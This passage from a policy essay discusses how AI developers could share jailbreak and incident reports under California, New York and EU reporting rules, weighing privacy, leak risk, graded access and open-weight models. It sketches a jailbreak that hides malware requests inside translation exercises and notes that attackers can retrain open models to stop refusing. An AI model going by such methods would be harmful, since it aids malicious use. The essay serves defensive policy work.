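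The Frontier Model Forum worries that sharing information could trigger a duty to report. A law could ease this worry by saying that a message to a sharing group is not in itself a determination that an incident has occurred. This would reassure an engineer who wants to describe something odd before anyone understands it. It would not help OpenAI in the example above, because OpenAI's duty comes from the incident it found. A rule that excused OpenAI would let companies avoid reporting serious incidents by sharing them with the group.

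The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already worked out the cause. The European code mostly avoids this by asking for basic facts first and a full analysis of the cause later. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. In July, Anthropic hastily judged that its break-ins were mainly operational failures, which suggests the extra time is useful.

### Customers' privacy

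Threat indicators are often information about people. Just Security cites a think tank's list of material that would help American companies detect distillation. The list includes account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, some of which could identify a customer. Under European law, even a network address can count as personal data. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, but it is less clear that this covers a list of people who asked a chatbot about pathogens.

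Before companies share an indicator, the 2015 Act requires them to remove personal information they know is not directly related to a threat. They can also use hashes, which are short codes calculated from a piece of text. Two developers that hash the same prompt get the same code, so they can find a match without showing each other the prompt. But changing one letter produces a completely different code, so an attacker who rewords his prompts will escape detection. Hashing also does little to protect email addresses, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for a match.

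Even a fairly accurate indicator can harm innocent customers. Suppose 100 of a developer's million users are attackers, and a shared pattern of behaviour flags 90 of them but also 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,090 accounts, and only about one in twelve would belong to an attacker. If every developer closed its flagged accounts, about a thousand innocent people at each company could lose service, possibly without learning why. Recipients should therefore treat a match as a reason to look more closely, which takes staff time that small developers may not have.

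### A collection of working attacks

A shared collection of jailbreaks is useful to defenders, and it would be even more useful to a thief. SB 53's authors recognised a similar danger in incident reports, which they exempted from public records requests partly because publication could threaten public safety. The danger grows with the number of organisations that hold a copy. If each of n organisations independently has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

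1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Who holds the full attacks | Copies | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers | 6 | 11% |
| Thirty developers | 30 | 45% |
| An intermediary and two affected developers | 3 | 6% |

The 2% figure is invented, but the pattern explains why a group might hesitate to grow, since a small group already gets most of the benefit of pooling. The best reason to admit more companies is to protect them and their users, and most of these companies don't need the full collection for that.

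The last row of the table shows the effect of graded access. Every member receives a short description of an attack, but only those with vulnerable models receive a working version. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels documents with colours from red to clear to show how widely a recipient may share them. The labels only work if people respect them. An intermediary can enforce the limits better by testing members' models itself and keeping the attack on its own systems. It then becomes the most attractive target for attackers, and its mistakes matter more, because a developer it wrongly considers safe will never see the attack. It can reduce the damage from a leak by deleting attacks once the affected developers have fixed their models.

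### Reports that are hard to use

A report is of little use without context, and for a jailbreak the missing context is often its success rate. If a jailbreak works in 5% of attempts, a recipient who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no success and may wrongly conclude that its model is safe. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%.

Common formats can prompt people to include such details. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, created STIX, a format that lets one company's software read another's threat indicators. It also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, which gives each method a standard name so that companies can tell when they are describing the same one. In 2024 it launched a scheme for organisations to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

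However, a format doesn't ensure that people fill it in well. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service uses STIX, and recipients still complained that its indicators lacked context. Formats also serve different readers. The European Commission (2025) sought to align its draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems with a common reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Consistent reports would help officials compare incidents across countries, but an engineer trying to block a jailbreak needs the prompt and the model's settings. The Forum's draft severity scale is more useful to her because she could use it to decide which of 50 reports to read first.

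Somebody still has to check the reports. According to Mondaq, Gold Eagle checks reports of software flaws, then passes them on through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A similar service for flaws in AI models would need permission to attack every member's models, and it would need staff who could tell a new attack method from a reworded old one.

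### Developers outside the group

The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, and Just Security points out that none is a start-up. Attackers can use start-ups' models too, and start-ups can't afford much research of their own. But they can seem unattractive as members because they may see few attacks and have weak security. The Forum could send them warnings and defences without giving them the full attacks or requiring them to contribute. This would allow some free riding, though small companies often have little to contribute anyway.

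Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as a company that runs a model on its own servers can. A downloaded model runs on someone else's computer without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot replace or delete it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it.

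Makers of ordinary software face the same difficulty, but most people with a faulty web browser want the update because the fault puts them at risk. Someone who uses an AI model to write malicious software prefers the faulty version. If a million people had downloaded a model and 99% installed the correction, 10,000 old copies would remain, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker could also cheaply train the corrected version to stop refusing, and would have no reason to run any filters that came with it.

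Warnings are therefore most valuable to open-weight developers before they release a model, which may leave little time. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months in 2025, according to Just Security. If a closed developer discovers a dangerous ability and takes three months to decide whether to tell anyone, an open model with the same ability could be only weeks away. After a release, a warning can still help the cloud companies that run open models for customers, because they can add filters on their own servers. It can also protect honest users from flaws that put them at risk, since those users have a reason to update.

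Chinese companies are the hardest to include. American developers use the Forum partly to detect copying by Chinese rivals, so they are unlikely to want those rivals as members. Chinese rules in force since 2021 also require makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days, and restrict what anyone may tell foreign organisations about unpublished flaws. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw, but an American developer would have to assume that a warning to DeepSeek might soon reach Chinese officials.

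Some information would help rivals in any country without giving an attacker much. A good example is Anthropic's advice on running hacking tests safely, which the company published. Publishing advice also avoids having to decide who belongs to the group.

### What compulsory reporting could add

A reporting law can cover developers that belong to no voluntary group. SB 53's reporting duty applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they belong to the Forum. But only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. New York can fine the same class of developer up to $3 million for repeated violations.

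Compulsory reports currently do little for other developers, because they go to officials. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, and another developer could not fix much with so little detail. California must publish an annual summary without company names starting in January 2027, and New York must do so from 2028. An incident that California reviewed in February could remain unknown to other developers until the following January.

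The European code requires much more useful information, including the chain of events, safeguard failures and any related patterns of near misses. If officials could turn such a report into a short anonymous alert within a few days, other developers would benefit even when the reporting company preferred not to share it. New York's office has some room to try this, since it may consider additional rules on publishing information after an incident. It would need technical staff to do it well because, as the Forum rightly says, requiring companies to send reports does not enable anyone to act on them.

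Mandatory reporting can supplement voluntary sharing but not replace it, because most jailbreaks and near misses don't meet the legal definition of an incident. Broadening the definition would capture more of them, but it would also make the serious cases harder to find among thousands of minor ones and give lawyers more reason to check every message.

### One report, from discovery to a rival's fix

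An invented case shows how the remedies might work together. Developer A notices 40 accounts using a jailbreak that hides requests for malicious software inside a translation exercise. The jailbreak works in about 5% of attempts. Developers A, B and C belong to a sharing group with a neutral intermediary, and C publishes open-weight models.

| Day | What happens | What the sender removes or holds back | Where it could stall |
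|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A closes the accounts and writes an internal report | Nothing yet | Staff treat it as routine abuse and tell nobody |
| 1 | A's lawyer reviews the report, and A sends it to the intermediary | Customers' conversations, the filter's design, any mention of unreleased models; A replaces email addresses with hashes | The lawyer can't tell whether A must also notify an authority |
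| 3 | The intermediary tries the jailbreak 100 times on each member's models and rates its severity | A's name | Testers lack access to some models, or the queue is long |
| 4 | B and C, whose models are vulnerable, receive the working prompts; the other members receive a description and the hashes | The working prompts, for members that don't need them | Nobody at B has the job of reading such reports |
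| 6 | B updates its filter and searches its records; C corrects its next model and warns cloud companies that host the current one | Nothing further | The new filter refuses too many real translators |
| 7 | B and C report back, and the intermediary tells A and deletes the prompts | B's customer data and the details of its filter | Nobody reports back |

If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of happening on time, the whole process would finish on time only about 53% of the time. The group can help prevent some delays by agreeing in advance what a report should contain and whom to call at each company, so that A's lawyer reviews a familiar form and someone at B expects the report. Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because B may recognise A's model from the style of the prompts.

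B's search could also create new legal work. Suppose that on day 6 B finds that one of its customers used the jailbreak to write software that seriously disrupted a European power company. B would normally have two days to report this under the EU code. A, whose warning led to the discovery, might have nothing to report. B's lawyers might then want to read later warnings before the engineers do, which would slow down the fixes.

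Companies would find reporting back the easiest step to skip, since B already has what it needs. But without it, A never learns whether its warning helped. The next time one of A's engineers wants to share a flaw and the lawyer lists the risks, the engineer won't be able to point to a rival that fixed its model because of the last report.
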